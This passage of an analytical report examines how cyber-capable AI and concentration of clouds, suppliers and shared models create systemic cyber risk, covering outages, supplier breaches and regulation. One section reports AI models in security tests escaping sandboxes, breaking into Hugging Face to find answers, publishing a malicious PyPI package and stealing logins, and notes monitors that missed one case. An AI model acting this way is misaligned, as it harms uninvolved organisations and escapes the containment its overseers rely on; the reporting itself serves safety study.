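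Computers can also share less visible code below the operating system. Geer's example was ASN.1, a standard notation for data that computers exchange. By his account, software to process it was so hard to write that virtually the whole world relied on one code base. Geer argued that the danger lies in everyone using the same implementation, not in sharing a standard, which different vendors can implement separately. He was answering critics who had said that if monocultures were dangerous, shared standards such as the internet's basic protocols must be too.

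That answer covers most flaws but not those in the standard. Stamp noted that diversity can't prevent an attack on a protocol, since every correct implementation shares the flaw. The Air Force workshop also counted standards as a form of monoculture. For these flaws, early access has to include the people who write the standard, because no vendor can change it alone.

AI may make software variety cheaper. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) describes new interest in writing many versions of a program, now that language models have cut the cost. A bank could perhaps afford a second, separately written payment system that would have been too expensive to have people write. But the two systems may contain the same mistakes if the same AI model wrote both, and they will share any mistake in the specification they both follow.

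AI also makes diverse systems cheaper to attack. Diversity helps partly because an attacker must write a new exploit for each system, which used to take scarce experts. In October, an open-weight model produced Firefox exploits for roughly $1,000 each. At that price, exploits for ten platforms would cost about $10,000, which would not deter a serious criminal group. Diversity keeps some value because the attacker still has to find ten flaws and avoid detection ten times. It will protect least just after attackers get a much better model, unless the owners of most platforms have used the head start to repair them.

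## Cloud concentration and what recent outages show

Organisations that choose different software often still run it on computers rented from the same few companies. Businesses spent $168 billion on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 (Haranas, 2026, *Cloud Market Share Q3*). Amazon Web Services (AWS) took 26% of it, Microsoft 19% and Google 16%. All three have had access to Claude Mythos Preview since April.

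Together they hold 61% of the market, no higher a share than three years earlier. Their combined share had risen slowly to 63% by late 2025, according to Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025), then fell as newcomers such as SpaceX (3%) and Anthropic (2%) grew. The sum of squared market shares is about 0.14, the same as for seven equal providers, so by that measure the cloud market looks fairly diverse.

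### Dependence that market shares miss

A company depends on its suppliers' clouds as well as its own. A shop that runs all its own computers still can't take card payments if its payment processor runs on AWS and AWS goes down. Suppose a company has k essential suppliers, and each independently picks a given cloud with probability equal to that cloud's market share, s. The chance that at least one supplier uses that cloud is then 1 − (1 − s)ᵏ.

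| Provider | Market share | Chance with 5 suppliers | Chance with 10 suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | 26% | 78% | 95% |
| Microsoft | 19% | 65% | 88% |
| Google | 16% | 58% | 83% |

With ten suppliers, about two companies in three would depend on all three clouds at once.

Spending shares don't show how many suppliers use each cloud, though, and plenty of suppliers don't use one. TechTarget's *The big three grab two-thirds of $107B cloud market in Q3* cites an analyst's estimate that 36% of all computing work ran in clouds in 2025, the same share as on companies' own premises. But even if only one supplier in ten used AWS, a company with ten suppliers would have a 65% chance of depending on it through at least one of them. Working fallbacks at the suppliers would reduce the danger, but a customer can't easily check for them.

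Dependencies also exist inside each cloud. AWS divides its business into regions so that a failure in one should leave the others running. But on the night of 19 October 2025, a fault in its Northern Virginia region stopped some customers in other regions from signing in to AWS's control panel. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025), many customers of Redshift, an AWS database service, couldn't run queries for about an hour and a half, even if all their data was in another region such as Frankfurt, because a defect made Redshift look up its users in Northern Virginia.

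### How the large outages happened

The original fault in Northern Virginia was small. Two AWS programs were updating the records that tell other computers where to find DynamoDB, a database that many AWS services rely on. One program had fallen behind and overwrote a new set of records with an old one. The other then deleted the old set as out of date, which left DynamoDB with no address.

DynamoDB was working again in under three hours, but the outage lasted fourteen and a half hours. AWS's servers had lost contact with the system that manages them, and that system couldn't keep up when so many tried to reconnect at once. AWS had no established procedure for this. Signal stopped working, and Slack and Zoom had problems, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What caused the large AWS outage?*. The outage-tracking site Downdetector received more than 17 million reports about 3,500 organisations,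 according to *A single point of failure triggered the Amazon outage affecting millions*.

Nine days later Microsoft made a faulty change to the service that routes web traffic into its Azure cloud, and a software defect let the change past the checks that should have blocked it. In November 2025 a database change at Cloudflare doubled the size of a file that its servers use to spot bots. The larger file exceeded a limit in the software and crashed it. In February 2026 a Cloudflare clean-up program treated a blank value as an instruction to remove everything. The program withdrew about 1,100 blocks of customers' internet addresses, according to *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026).

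Microsoft's outage of 12 November 2026 began with a July update that introduced a defect into the gateway servers for Exchange Online, its cloud email service. The defect caused no trouble until the servers came under heavy load. Microsoft (2026) attributes that load to planned maintenance that had reduced capacity, Teams traffic that had moved to the same servers, and peak hours in North America. None of these conditions was unusual. When some servers froze, the system automatically sent their traffic to the rest.

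When some servers freeze, their load shifts to the others and can overload them. If ten servers each run at 70% of capacity and three freeze, the other seven run at 100%. If a fourth freezes, the remaining six each receive 117% of their capacity and all go down. In November more than 80% of the affected servers stopped responding, according to Lacsina in *Microsoft reveals how July software bug triggered global outage*.

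| Outage | Cause | Duration | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | Faulty update to security software | 78 minutes until withdrawal, days of repairs | 8.5 million Windows computers |
| AWS, October 2025 | Programs overwrote each other's records | 14.5 hours | Reports about 3,500 organisations |
| Microsoft Azure, October 2025 | Faulty configuration change | Over 8 hours | Microsoft 365, Xbox, Alaska Airlines |
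| Cloudflare, November 2025 | Oversized file crashed servers | About 3 hours for most sites, nearly 6 in all | X, ChatGPT and many other sites |
| AWS, March 2026 | Drone strikes on data centres | Further disruption weeks later | United Arab Emirates and Bahrain |
| Google Cloud, October 2026 | Cable fault, then slow switch to backup power | About 6 hours | HSBC, Lloyds, Royal Mail and others in the UK |
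| Microsoft 365, November 2026 | Hidden defect under heavy load | Just under a day for some customers | 74 countries |

The figure of 74 countries comes from *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (Constantin, 2026), and the duration comes from *The Great Exchange Online Outage of November 2026* (Redmond, 2026). Google's failure affected only one of its three data-centre zones in London, but large banks still had trouble. Presumably some of their systems, or the Google services those systems relied on, weren't spread across all three zones.

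Loss estimates are hard to compare because they cover different things. Parametrix, which insures against cloud outages, put the direct loss from the CrowdStrike update at $5.4 billion for the 500 largest US companies, excluding Microsoft. CyberCube estimated that insurers would pay between $38 million and $581 million for the AWS outage, a roughly fifteenfold range. An analyst at Forrester, a research firm, put the cost of Cloudflare's failure at roughly $250 million to $300 million. The evidence on losses for November 2026 is so far mostly anecdotal, such as a Microsoft reseller's remark that customers had lost "millions and millions of dollars".

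Ordinary downtime costs far more in total than large shared outages. *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026 (So Far)* (Millward, 2026) cites an estimate by the software company Splunk that each of the world's 2,000 largest companies loses an average of $300 million a year to unplanned outages. Parametrix's figure averages about $11 million per company, less than 4% of that. Splunk sells tools for preventing downtime and the two groups of companies differ, but ordinary downtime would still cost more even if the comparison were off by several times. Large shared outages matter for systemic risk because everyone loses service on the same day.

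### What an accident can show about an attack

Apart from the drone strikes, every outage in the table was an accident. Attacks account for a larger share of smaller incidents. Splunk attributes about 30% of all downtime events to cybersecurity problems.

Even the provider may not know at first whether an attack or a fault caused an outage. Cloudflare's engineers initially suspected a flood of malicious traffic in November 2025. After the failures of November 2026, US officials spent days telling the public that no hacker was involved.

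Accidental outages show who depends on a provider, since customers lose service whatever the cause, but they are little help in estimating how likely an attack is. To cause the AWS outage deliberately, an outsider would have had to gain control of AWS's management systems, which is much harder than making a mistake there as an employee.

A successful attack would probably also do more damage than the recent outages did. In the AWS outage, servers that were already running stayed healthy, and the engineers who repaired the records knew how the system worked. An attacker could delete data and backups, choose the busiest hour of the year, and attack again. Weeks after the strikes of March 2026, further drone activity disrupted AWS in the same region. Customers coped by moving their work to other AWS data centres, but an attack on management systems that several regions share could prevent that.

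### Fast patches and bad updates

CrowdStrike, another founding member of Project Glasswing, makes security software that runs deep inside Windows. On 19 July 2024 it sent customers a small file describing new attack methods to look for. The file required the software to check 21 values, but the software supplied only 20, and the attempt to read the missing one crashed Windows. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million computers had received it by then. Many crashed again at every restart, so staff had to repair them by hand. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights.

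Microsoft estimated that under 1% of all Windows computers were affected, but those included machines at airlines, banks and hospitals, the customers most likely to buy strong security software.

CrowdStrike sent the file to everyone at once because new attack methods spread quickly. Customers could delay new versions of its software but not files like this one. After the outage, CrowdStrike began releasing these files in stages and gave customers some control over the timing.

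A staged release trades one danger for another. Suppose a vendor sends a patch to a small test group, waits d days, and then sends it to everyone else. Let q be the chance that the patch is bad in a way the test group would reveal, and let a be the chance per day that an attacker breaks into an unpatched computer. If a crash costs C and a break-in costs B, waiting is worthwhile when:

$$q\,C > a\,d\,B$$

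The size of the test group doesn't affect how long the vendor should wait, because both the benefit and the cost of waiting fall on the remaining computers. As an invented example, suppose one patch in 1,000 is bad, a crash costs $500 and a break-in costs $5,000. If attackers get into one unpatched computer in 100,000 each day, the vendor can reasonably wait up to ten days. If better tools let them get into one in 1,000 each day, that limit falls to about two and a half hours. The example leaves out that a crash costs more when millions of other computers need the same technicians, which is a reason to wait longer.

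A wait of two and a half hours would have been long enough to catch CrowdStrike's faulty file, because the crashes were immediate, but a short wait doesn't catch slower faults. Microsoft's July defect stayed hidden for more than three months, and the company's newer servers were more vulnerable to it than the ones in its test labs, according to iTnews' *Microsoft says three-month-old bug behind global M365 outage*. Microsoft fixed a record number of vulnerabilities that July, but that doesn't show that a security fix introduced the defect.

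More patches also mean more chances of a bad one. Oracle's July update contained 309 fixes in 2025 and 1,449 in 2026. If each fix independently had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a mass failure, the update's risk would have risen from 3% to 13.5%. The true increase should be smaller, because fixes ship in bundles that the vendor tests together.

The rush to patch may have caused the outages of November 2026. Exchange Online failed on 12 November. *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that a network failure the next day at the Federal Aviation Administration, which runs US air traffic control, led to more than 12,000 flight cancellations. Over the following days, JPMorganChase, United Airlines, Apple and the National Security Agency also had failures. Jay Clayton, the US Director of National Intelligence, said that companies were patching on a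 much larger scale than before. *Jay Clayton addresses concerns amid widespread tech outages* (Price and Claman, 2026) reports that he specifically blamed patches that fix a flaw in PHP, a language that runs many websites.

The organisations' own accounts only loosely fit this explanation. The FAA's trouble began when workers replaced copper wire with fibre-optic cable, and the extra data overwhelmed an older system. JPMorganChase blamed a software bug and Apple an internal update, according to ABC News' *US officials say recent tech outages caused by push to fix vulnerabilities* (2026). The NSA cited scheduled maintenance and did not mention PHP, according to EconoTimes' *Clayton Says U.S. Outages Show No Signs of a Coordinated Cyberattack* (2026). Apple's update and the NSA's maintenance may well have included security patches, but none of the explanations so far proves it. Vasant Dhar,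 a data scientist at New York University, told ABC News that nobody had fully explained anything.

Cloudflare's outage on 5 December 2025 is a clearer case. The company was changing its firewall to protect customers from a serious flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. One change went through a system that reaches every server within seconds, and for 25 minutes it broke about 28% of the web traffic that Cloudflare handles. The hurry was reasonable because attackers were moving quickly, but the damage happened because the system did not release changes in stages.

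A head start can ease this trade-off. While only defenders know about a flaw, the daily chance of a break-in is low, so a vendor can release its fix slowly. The benefit is largest for cloud providers, which can repair their own servers in stages without publishing a patch.

### Rented systems and self-run ones

Evidence on whether clouds fail less often than the systems they replace is hard to find, partly because small firms don't publish reports when their servers break. Microsoft's email software allows an unusually direct comparison, since customers can run Exchange on their own servers or rent it as Exchange Online.

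In early 2021 hackers used four zero-days to break into Exchange servers that customers ran themselves. The journalist Brian Krebs reported at least 30,000 victims in the United States alone, and Microsoft said that Exchange Online was not affected. Every server owner had to install the patch, and many were slow to do so. The November 2026 outage hit Exchange Online instead, and by Deutscher's account about 450 million people lost their email. The defect existed only in a configuration that Microsoft uses for Exchange Online, not in standard Windows, so customers who ran their own servers should have been safe from it.

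One product can't settle the question, but the pattern is what one would expect. A specialist provider with thousands of engineers patches faster than a dentist's office, while its rare mistakes affect all its customers at once. Hosted services can also be broken into. In 2023, hackers used a stolen Microsoft key to read Exchange Online mailboxes at about two dozen organisations, including US government departments.

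Even if a cloud service is down for no more hours a year than a firm's own server, its failures also cut off many of the firm's customers and suppliers. The firm has little reason to consider this when choosing a provider, but a finance ministry does.

Systems that institutions run themselves can also be single points of failure. The euro area's central banks run the TARGET payment services themselves, and an outage there in February 2025 disrupted core financial markets. Moving a similar system out of a commercial cloud would change who operates it, but just as many banks would rely on it.

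According to InfoQ (2025), the AWS outage started a debate among engineers about whether to leave the public cloud or spread systems over several regions. Customers who kept copies of their DynamoDB tables in other regions could still use those copies, though they fell behind. Using several regions would be much cheaper for most firms than building everything twice on two rival clouds, but it offers less protection because the regions share some sign-in systems.

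### How regulators treat these dependencies

In *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector*, a June 2026 International Monetary Fund (IMF) staff note, Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues distinguish shared infrastructure, where banks use the same technology, from third-party concentration, where they depend on the same company. They argue that AI makes shared infrastructure more dangerous by letting attackers find and use one weakness at many institutions within a short time.

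Adrian and colleagues found that supervisors have few standard measures of how much firms depend on common providers, and that supervisory coverage varies between countries. Firms and authorities may therefore not know where the most important concentrations are. Adrian and colleagues recommend extending the existing rules for critical suppliers to AI developers as well as cloud providers, assessing how easily customers could replace each one, and practising for the failure of a common provider. They also want banks to limit how far an intruder can move after getting in. They think policymakers can't rely on restricting access to a few powerful models.

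The EU already supervises some technology providers directly. Its Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied to financial firms since January 2025, lets the European supervisory authorities designate providers as critical. The first list, in November 2025, had 19 providers, including AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft. The authorities can demand documents, inspect premises and recommend changes. A provider that refuses to cooperate faces daily penalties of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover, for up to six months.

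The authorities can't force a provider to follow a recommendation. As a last resort, national supervisors can tell banks to stop using a provider, but this threat is barely credible when many banks couldn't leave their cloud within a year. The authorities published the list on 18 November 2025, the day of Cloudflare's large outage. It did not include Cloudflare, CrowdStrike, Anthropic or OpenAI.

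The UK has a similar law. Since January 2025 the Bank of England and the financial regulators have had rules requiring "critical third parties" to test their resilience and report serious incidents. The rules bind only companies that the Treasury designates, and a year later it had designated none, which Parliament's Treasury Committee criticised. The Bank also co-chairs a consortium with industry that studies AI risks, including supplier concentration.

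Neither law caps how much of the financial system may depend on one provider. The EU requires each bank to consider concentration before signing an important contract, but a bank knows mainly about its own contracts. If early access to cyber-capable models makes the largest clouds safer, each bank that moves to them can meet this requirement while the financial system as a whole grows more dependent on them.

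## Firms with access as targets and as sources of accidents

Early access to a cyber-capable model gives attackers more to gain from breaking into a large cloud provider, although a bank may move to that provider because it is hard to break into. An attacker who broke into a member of Project Glasswing might be able to use the model, as outsiders did on the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, or might get a list of flaws that the member had found but not yet fixed. Attackers already had much to gain from breaking into a large supplier, because they could reach its customers through it.

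Let q be the chance that an attack succeeds, V what a success is worth to the attacker, and C the cost of trying. The attack is worth trying when:

$$q\,V > C$$

Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of breaking into a regional bank and stealing $1 million, an expected gain of $100,000. A software vendor has better defences, so the chance is only 1%, but access to its customers' systems is worth $50 million, an expected gain of $500,000. The vendor is ten times harder to break into but five times as attractive a target. If early access to the AI helps the vendor halve the attacker's chance of success, the expected gain falls to $250,000. If it also doubles the value of a break-in, the expected gain returns to $500,000. Early access makes a firm a less attractive target only if it cuts the attacker's chance of success by a larger factor than it raises the value of a break-in.

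These numbers are invented, and spies don't measure their gains in dollars. Past attacks on suppliers give a better idea of how large V can be.

### Poisoned updates

In 2020, about 18,000 organisations installed a SolarWinds update that Russia's foreign intelligence service had tampered with. By the White House's count, the service broke further into about 100 companies and nine US federal agencies, or 0.6% of the installations. The spies wanted to read secrets, and every extra break-in raised the chance of being caught. They went unnoticed for about nine months, until the security company FireEye, itself a SolarWinds customer, found an unfamiliar phone registered to an employee's login account.

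The 18,000 is a better guide than the 100 to what such an attack could do, because an attacker who wants to cause damage has no reason to limit the number of victims. In June 2017 Russian military hackers sent a destructive program, NotPetya, through an update to accounting software that many Ukrainian companies used. From there it spread around the world. The shipping company Maersk had to rebuild its computer network and put its losses at up to $300 million, and a former White House official estimated the total damage at $10 billion.

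A cyber-capable model would have been only a partial defence for SolarWinds. The attackers altered the program while the company's systems were assembling it, so a model searching the developers' source code for flaws would not have found the tampering. The model might have found whatever weakness first let the attackers in, but SolarWinds never established for certain what that was. A vendor with early access therefore has to examine the systems that build and send its updates as carefully as the product itself.

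### A stolen master key

The attackers who stole mail from Exchange Online in 2023 needed only one stolen key. A cloud provider uses a secret key to sign the digital tokens that prove who a user is, so anyone who holds the key can forge them. The fullest account is the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The US government had set up the board, a panel of officials and industry experts, to investigate major incidents.

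Microsoft created a signing key for consumer accounts in 2016 and meant to retire it in March 2021, but delayed. Storm-0558, a hacking group with ties to the Chinese state, obtained the key. Because of a separate flaw in Microsoft's login system, business mailboxes also accepted tokens signed with it, so the group could open practically any Exchange Online mailbox in the world. Storm-0558 read the mail of just over 500 people at 22 organisations, including the US commerce secretary, and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department.

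The State Department discovered the intrusion through an alert that its own staff had written. The alert relied on a detailed log that Microsoft provided only to customers who paid for a premium licence. Microsoft then investigated 46 hypotheses about the theft, and nine months later it still did not know how or when the group had obtained the key.

The Cyber Safety Review Board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. Other cloud providers had controls that Microsoft lacked. Microsoft also left an inaccurate explanation of the theft on its website until March 2024, although it had admitted the error to the board in November 2023.

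A model could plausibly find a flaw that makes a login system accept the wrong kind of key. Microsoft also left an old key in service for two years too long, but that was a management failure it already knew about, so better tools for finding flaws would not have helped.

### Stolen lists of unfixed flaws

F5 makes BIG-IP, a product that manages traffic to organisations' websites and applications. *Threat Brief*, from Palo Alto Networks' research team Unit 42, reported more than 600,000 machines behind BIG-IP systems exposed to the internet. On 9 August 2025, F5 detected an intruder with long-standing access to its systems. According to SiliconANGLE's *F5 says nation-state actor breached internal systems, stole BIG-IP development files* (2025), the intruder had taken some of BIG-IP's source code and information about flaws that F5 had not yet disclosed.

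F5 told the public 67 days later, on 15 October, after the US Justice Department had approved a delay. It released patches for 44 flaws at the same time, including those whose details had been stolen, according to BeyondMachines, a security news site. The US government gave its civilian agencies a week to install them. The delay left F5's customers unaware of the theft, but announcing it without patches would have alerted other attackers while customers could do little to protect themselves.

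The law firm Lowenstein Sandler notes that outside investigators found no sign of tampering with F5's source code or update process. The thieves, whom investigators linked to China, took information that could help them attack customers one at a time, but they did not gain the ability to send an update to all of them. This makes the F5 theft less dangerous than the SolarWinds breach.

The number of flaws a thief can steal depends on how fast a firm finds them and how long it takes to fix them:

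$$\text{open flaws} = \text{flaws found per month} \times \text{average months to fix}$$

A vendor that finds 20 flaws a month and takes three months to fix each has about 60 open at any time. If a restricted model helps it find 200 a month and each still takes three months to fix, it has about 600 open. Finding the flaws doesn't create them, but a stolen list would save an attacker the search, even though the attacker could have found some of them anyway. The list would be most useful during the head start, when attackers don't have a model that could find the flaws for them. A thief with a list of the unpatched open-source flaws in Anthropic's record would have them all at once, whereas outsiders would rediscover only some of them each year.

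A vendor does better to spend the money for its next scan on engineers who fix the flaws the last one found. Searching more slowly would also keep its list of unfixed flaws short, but it would leave more flaws for attackers to find later.

The US National Security Agency (NSA) lost a collection of software flaws it had kept for its own use. Former officials told the Washington Post that the NSA had used EternalBlue, a Windows exploit, for more than five years. The agency warned Microsoft after learning of the theft, and Microsoft released a patch on 14 March 2017. A month later, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the exploit.

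WannaCry, a worm that used the EternalBlue exploit, struck 59 days after Microsoft released a patch and infected more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. It disrupted at least 81 of the 236 National Health Service trusts in England. NotPetya used the same exploit 105 days after the patch, when some multinational companies were still vulnerable.

Glasswing members look for flaws to fix them, whereas the NSA kept its flaws to exploit them, so the members' lists should be much fresher than the NSA's. A thief has much less time to use a flaw that stays open for four months than one that stays open for five years, but WannaCry shows that a short time can be enough.

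### Early warnings that may leak

Through its Active Protections Program, which dates from 2008, Microsoft tells selected security companies about flaws up to two weeks before it publishes the patches, so that their products can block attacks from the first day. The scheme closely resembles today's access programmes, since chosen defenders get a head start in return for a promise of secrecy.

In May 2025 a researcher showed how to break into SharePoint, Microsoft's software for sharing documents, at a hacking contest in Berlin. Microsoft published patches on 8 July, but attacks had started the day before. The patches were incomplete, and Microsoft issued emergency updates about two weeks later. By then attackers had broken into roughly 400 organisations, including the agency that looks after the US nuclear arsenal. A manager at Trend Micro, which runs the contest, said that Microsoft had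 sent its partners warnings on 24 June, 3 July and 7 July. The manager suspected that one of the warnings had leaked.

The timing is suspicious, but it is weak evidence. About 53 days passed between the demonstration and the patches. If an attacker had found the flaw independently and was equally likely to start on any of those days, there was about a one-in-four chance of starting in the last two weeks. Microsoft still had some reason to worry, because in 2012 it had expelled a Chinese member for leaking. In August 2025 it stopped sending sample attack code to members in countries, including China, whose laws require companies to report flaws to the government.

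Leaked access to a model does less lasting damage than a leaked Microsoft warning, provided Anthropic or OpenAI notices the leak and cuts off the login. But knowledge of the flaws that members find with the model is as hard to take back as a warning that a member has already read. Microsoft now sends members less information, and Mythos 5 has a similarly limited version that gives customers a finished patch but no direct use of the model.

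### Accidents at the developers

Developers usually turn off a model's safeguards when they measure how dangerous it is. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased model on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that each require turning a real vulnerability into a working exploit. The models had no direct internet access and could install software only through an internal server. According to OpenAI (2026), the models found a zero-day in that server and moved through the research network until they reached a machine with an internet connection. They then inferred that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, might have the answers, and broke into its production database to get them.

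Hugging Face's staff detected and stopped the intruder, then disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing whose model was responsible. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its own models were responsible. Hugging Face had been investigating with open-source models, and OpenAI let it into the trusted-access programme only after the attack. In *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* (Willison, 2026), the programmer Simon Willison called the episode the strongest case yet that unequal access to models makes software harder to secure.

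OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which Claude had broken into real organisations. The prompts told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Neither of the two victims that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had noticed the break-in.

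In one of these tests, the restricted model Mythos 5 carried out a small supply-chain attack. It published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. PyPI's automatic checks removed the package after about an hour, but by then 15 real systems had run it. One belonged to a security company, and Mythos 5 stole the company's logins and used them to get further into its systems.

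Anthropic at first described the three incidents as closer to operational failures, because it said Claude had believed the targets were simulated. After a longer investigation, Anthropic withdrew that explanation. It now thinks Claude was reckless and interpreted the evidence in a biased way that let it continue the task. In a simulated replay, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic also found a fourth incident, from January, that its first search had missed. The UK's AISI has reported another from its own tests of Mythos 5.

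Meta disclosed a similar accident on 5 August. Claims Journal's *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, traces it to Irregular, the testing company that also ran the tests in which Claude reached the internet. Irregular said the same problem with its test environment was the cause and no model had escaped from a sandbox. One supplier's mistake therefore led to break-ins by two rival developers' models.

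Most members of the access programmes run models with some safeguards removed, so accidents like these could also happen to them. Three incidents in 141,006 runs is about one in 47,000. If 200 organisations each ran 1,000 practice attacks a year, that rate would produce about four incidents a year. This estimate is very rough because all of Anthropic's cases came from one supplier's misconfigured tests. Members that properly isolate their practice targets should have far fewer accidents, while those that test live systems might have more.

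Anthropic says the filters on its public model, Fable 5, would have blocked all three incidents it first reported. Vetted users get fewer of those filters, so protection depends more on monitoring. Anthropic's new monitors, which stop an action as it happens, reliably caught the same behaviour. Another type of monitor, which reads the model's reasoning afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 case because that reasoning led it to conclude that nothing real was at stake.

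Politicians reacted quickly. On 7 August the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) published a letter calling for federal testing standards, containment requirements and disclosure rules before a more serious accident occurs. Claims Journal reported that the Trump administration was preparing a voluntary testing framework and had told developers that the framework would not cover open-weight models.

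The EU has gone further. Its AI Office found the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered insufficient and sent both companies formal requests for information, Constantin (2026) reported in October in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. Among other things, the office asked whether the companies' models run in environments they can't break out of. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the European Commission could open formal investigations in December or January, with fines of up to 3% of yearly sales. The Commission was still assessing the replies on 6 December.

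The EU's AI Act exempts research, and the break-ins happened during tests, so the Act may not cover them. People familiar with the inquiry told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk, though some lawyers doubt it. If those lawyers are right, the law is weakest when a developer runs its strongest model with the safeguards off.

### Do large firms defend themselves best?

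Supporters of restricted access can reply that someone has to get access first, and that large firms protect themselves better than anyone else would. There is good evidence for the second claim. The SharePoint attacks of 2025 and the Exchange attacks of 2021 hit servers that customers ran themselves, not the versions Microsoft hosted. The cases above also can't show that large firms are breached more often, because a breach at a small business doesn't lead to a government inquiry.

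They do show that a large firm often isn't the one to discover its own breach.

| Incident | What the attackers had | Possible reach | Known victims | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SolarWinds, 2020 | Control of an update | 18,000 installations | About 100 companies, 9 US agencies | FireEye, a customer |
| Exchange Online, 2023 | A signing key | Practically every mailbox | 22 organisations | State Department, a customer |
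| SharePoint, 2025 | Perhaps a leaked warning | Servers that customers ran | About 400 organisations | An outside security company |
| F5, 2025 | Source code and unfixed flaws | Over 600,000 machines | None that F5 knew of in October 2025 | F5 |

Large firms also differ a great deal in how well they protect themselves. The Cyber Safety Review Board compared Microsoft with other cloud providers of similar importance and found that the others protected their keys better. Robert Joyce, who served on the board, wrote in *Cyber Safety Review Board* (2024) that he had since seen significant effort by Microsoft to improve its basic security. A different state-backed group had nevertheless got into Microsoft's corporate email and source code, in a break-in that the company disclosed in January 2024. These differences are a reason to choose members more by their security and less by how many customers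 they have. Anthropic partly does this by requiring new Glasswing members to meet its security requirements.

Patient attackers weaken the reply further. The industry links Storm-0558 to break-ins at Google and more than two dozen other companies in 2009, and to the 2011 theft of secret keys for login devices used by tens of millions of people. Suppose such a group has a 1% chance each month of getting into a well-defended firm. Its chance of getting in at least once over 15 years is 1 − 0.99¹⁸⁰, or 84%. If a restricted model halves the monthly chance, the 15-year chance falls only to 59%. A head start of several months makes little difference against a group that has been trying for decades, unless the firm uses it to make lasting improvements.

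One lasting improvement is to limit how many customers a single theft can expose. Suppose a provider replaces its one master key with 100 keys, each covering 1% of its customers, and each key has the same 1% chance a year of being stolen as the old one. The average number of exposed customers doesn't change. But if harm grows with the square of the number exposed at once, average harm falls about fiftyfold, as long as the thefts are independent. The hard part is storing the keys so that a thief who reaches one doesn't reach the rest. This gives the firm some of the benefit of diversity without its customers having to choose different suppliers.

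### Small projects that everyone uses

Some of the most widely used software belongs to no large firm. XZ Utils, a set of compression tools included in most versions of Linux, had a single volunteer maintainer. From 2021, a contributor using the name Jia Tan sent him useful improvements, while other accounts complained that he was too slow and pressed him to share control. Jia Tan became a co-maintainer and in early 2024 added a hidden back door that would have given its owner access to a large share of the world's Linux servers.

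Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, noticed that remote logins on a test machine were taking about half a second too long. He investigated and announced the back door on 29 March 2024, when it had reached only test versions of a few Linux distributions. A large firm's employee found it, but by luck, and in code that his employer didn't own. Nobody knows whether a cyber-capable model would have caught it. Jia Tan planted the back door deliberately and hid much of it in files that looked like test data, whereas the projects described so far mostly search source code for accidental mistakes.

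The flaw-finding programmes don't stop worms in package registries, because these worms spread through stolen logins. In September 2025, a worm called Shai-Hulud infected more than 500 packages on npm, the registry for JavaScript. On each maintainer's computer it reached, it searched for their login and used it to publish infected versions of their other packages. A second wave infected several hundred more packages that November, and further worms followed in 2026. A week before the first worm, an attacker tricked a volunteer npm maintainer into handing over a login and altered 18 packages with more than two billion downloads a week, a wider reach than SolarWinds by that measure.

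Large firms can still protect such projects. GitHub, which runs npm and belongs to Microsoft, responded to the worm by tightening its rules on who can publish a package and how. A single rule change at the registry protects maintainers who will never apply for a restricted model. Scanning helps too, as when PyPI removed Mythos 5's package within an hour, though 15 systems ran it before then.

Because Jia Tan had permission to publish, no registry rule would have stopped them. Projects like XZ Utils need more trustworthy people, which the access programmes mostly don't supply. At the launch of Project Glasswing, Anthropic promised far more in usage credits than it gave open-source groups in cash. A volunteer who is already behind can't do much with credits for a model that generates more reports. A second, paid maintainer would have made Jia Tan's offer of help much easier to refuse.

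## Relying on the same model and the same supplier

A second maintainer also helps a project because two people tend to overlook different mistakes. Members of Project Glasswing have less of that protection because they all search for flaws with the same Anthropic model. If the model tends to overlook one kind of flaw, that kind stays in every member's code, even when the members share no software. They also depend on one company to keep the model running. In June 2026, a government order made Anthropic withdraw its newest models from everyone within hours.

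### When the best tool is the wrong one to share

If everyone picks the most accurate tool, the overall result can be worse than if everyone used a less accurate one. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved this for hiring. In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool of candidates. Each firm ranks the candidates either by its own judgement or with an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. The firms then hire in random order, each taking its highest-ranked candidate who is still available.

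In their small example, an algorithm ranks three candidates A, C, B, but one firm's own ranking puts B first. If that firm uses its own ranking and the other uses the algorithm, they hire B and A. If both use the algorithm, they hire A and C. Suppose A, B and C are really worth 10, 8 and 3 to an employer (invented values). The two hires are then worth 18 in total in the first case and 13 in the second. The algorithm underrates B, but the firms lose value only if both use it.

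Kleinberg and Raghavan show that, however accurate human evaluators are, there is some more accurate algorithm that both firms will choose even though their combined hires would be better if neither did. The proof needs two conditions. The first condition is that when two independent rankings disagree about the best candidate, a ranking's first choice is still better on average than its second. The firm that hires second then has a reason to want its own ranking, because its competitor has already taken the top candidate on a shared one. The second condition is that a firm does better when its competitor ranks less accurately, because more good candidates are left.

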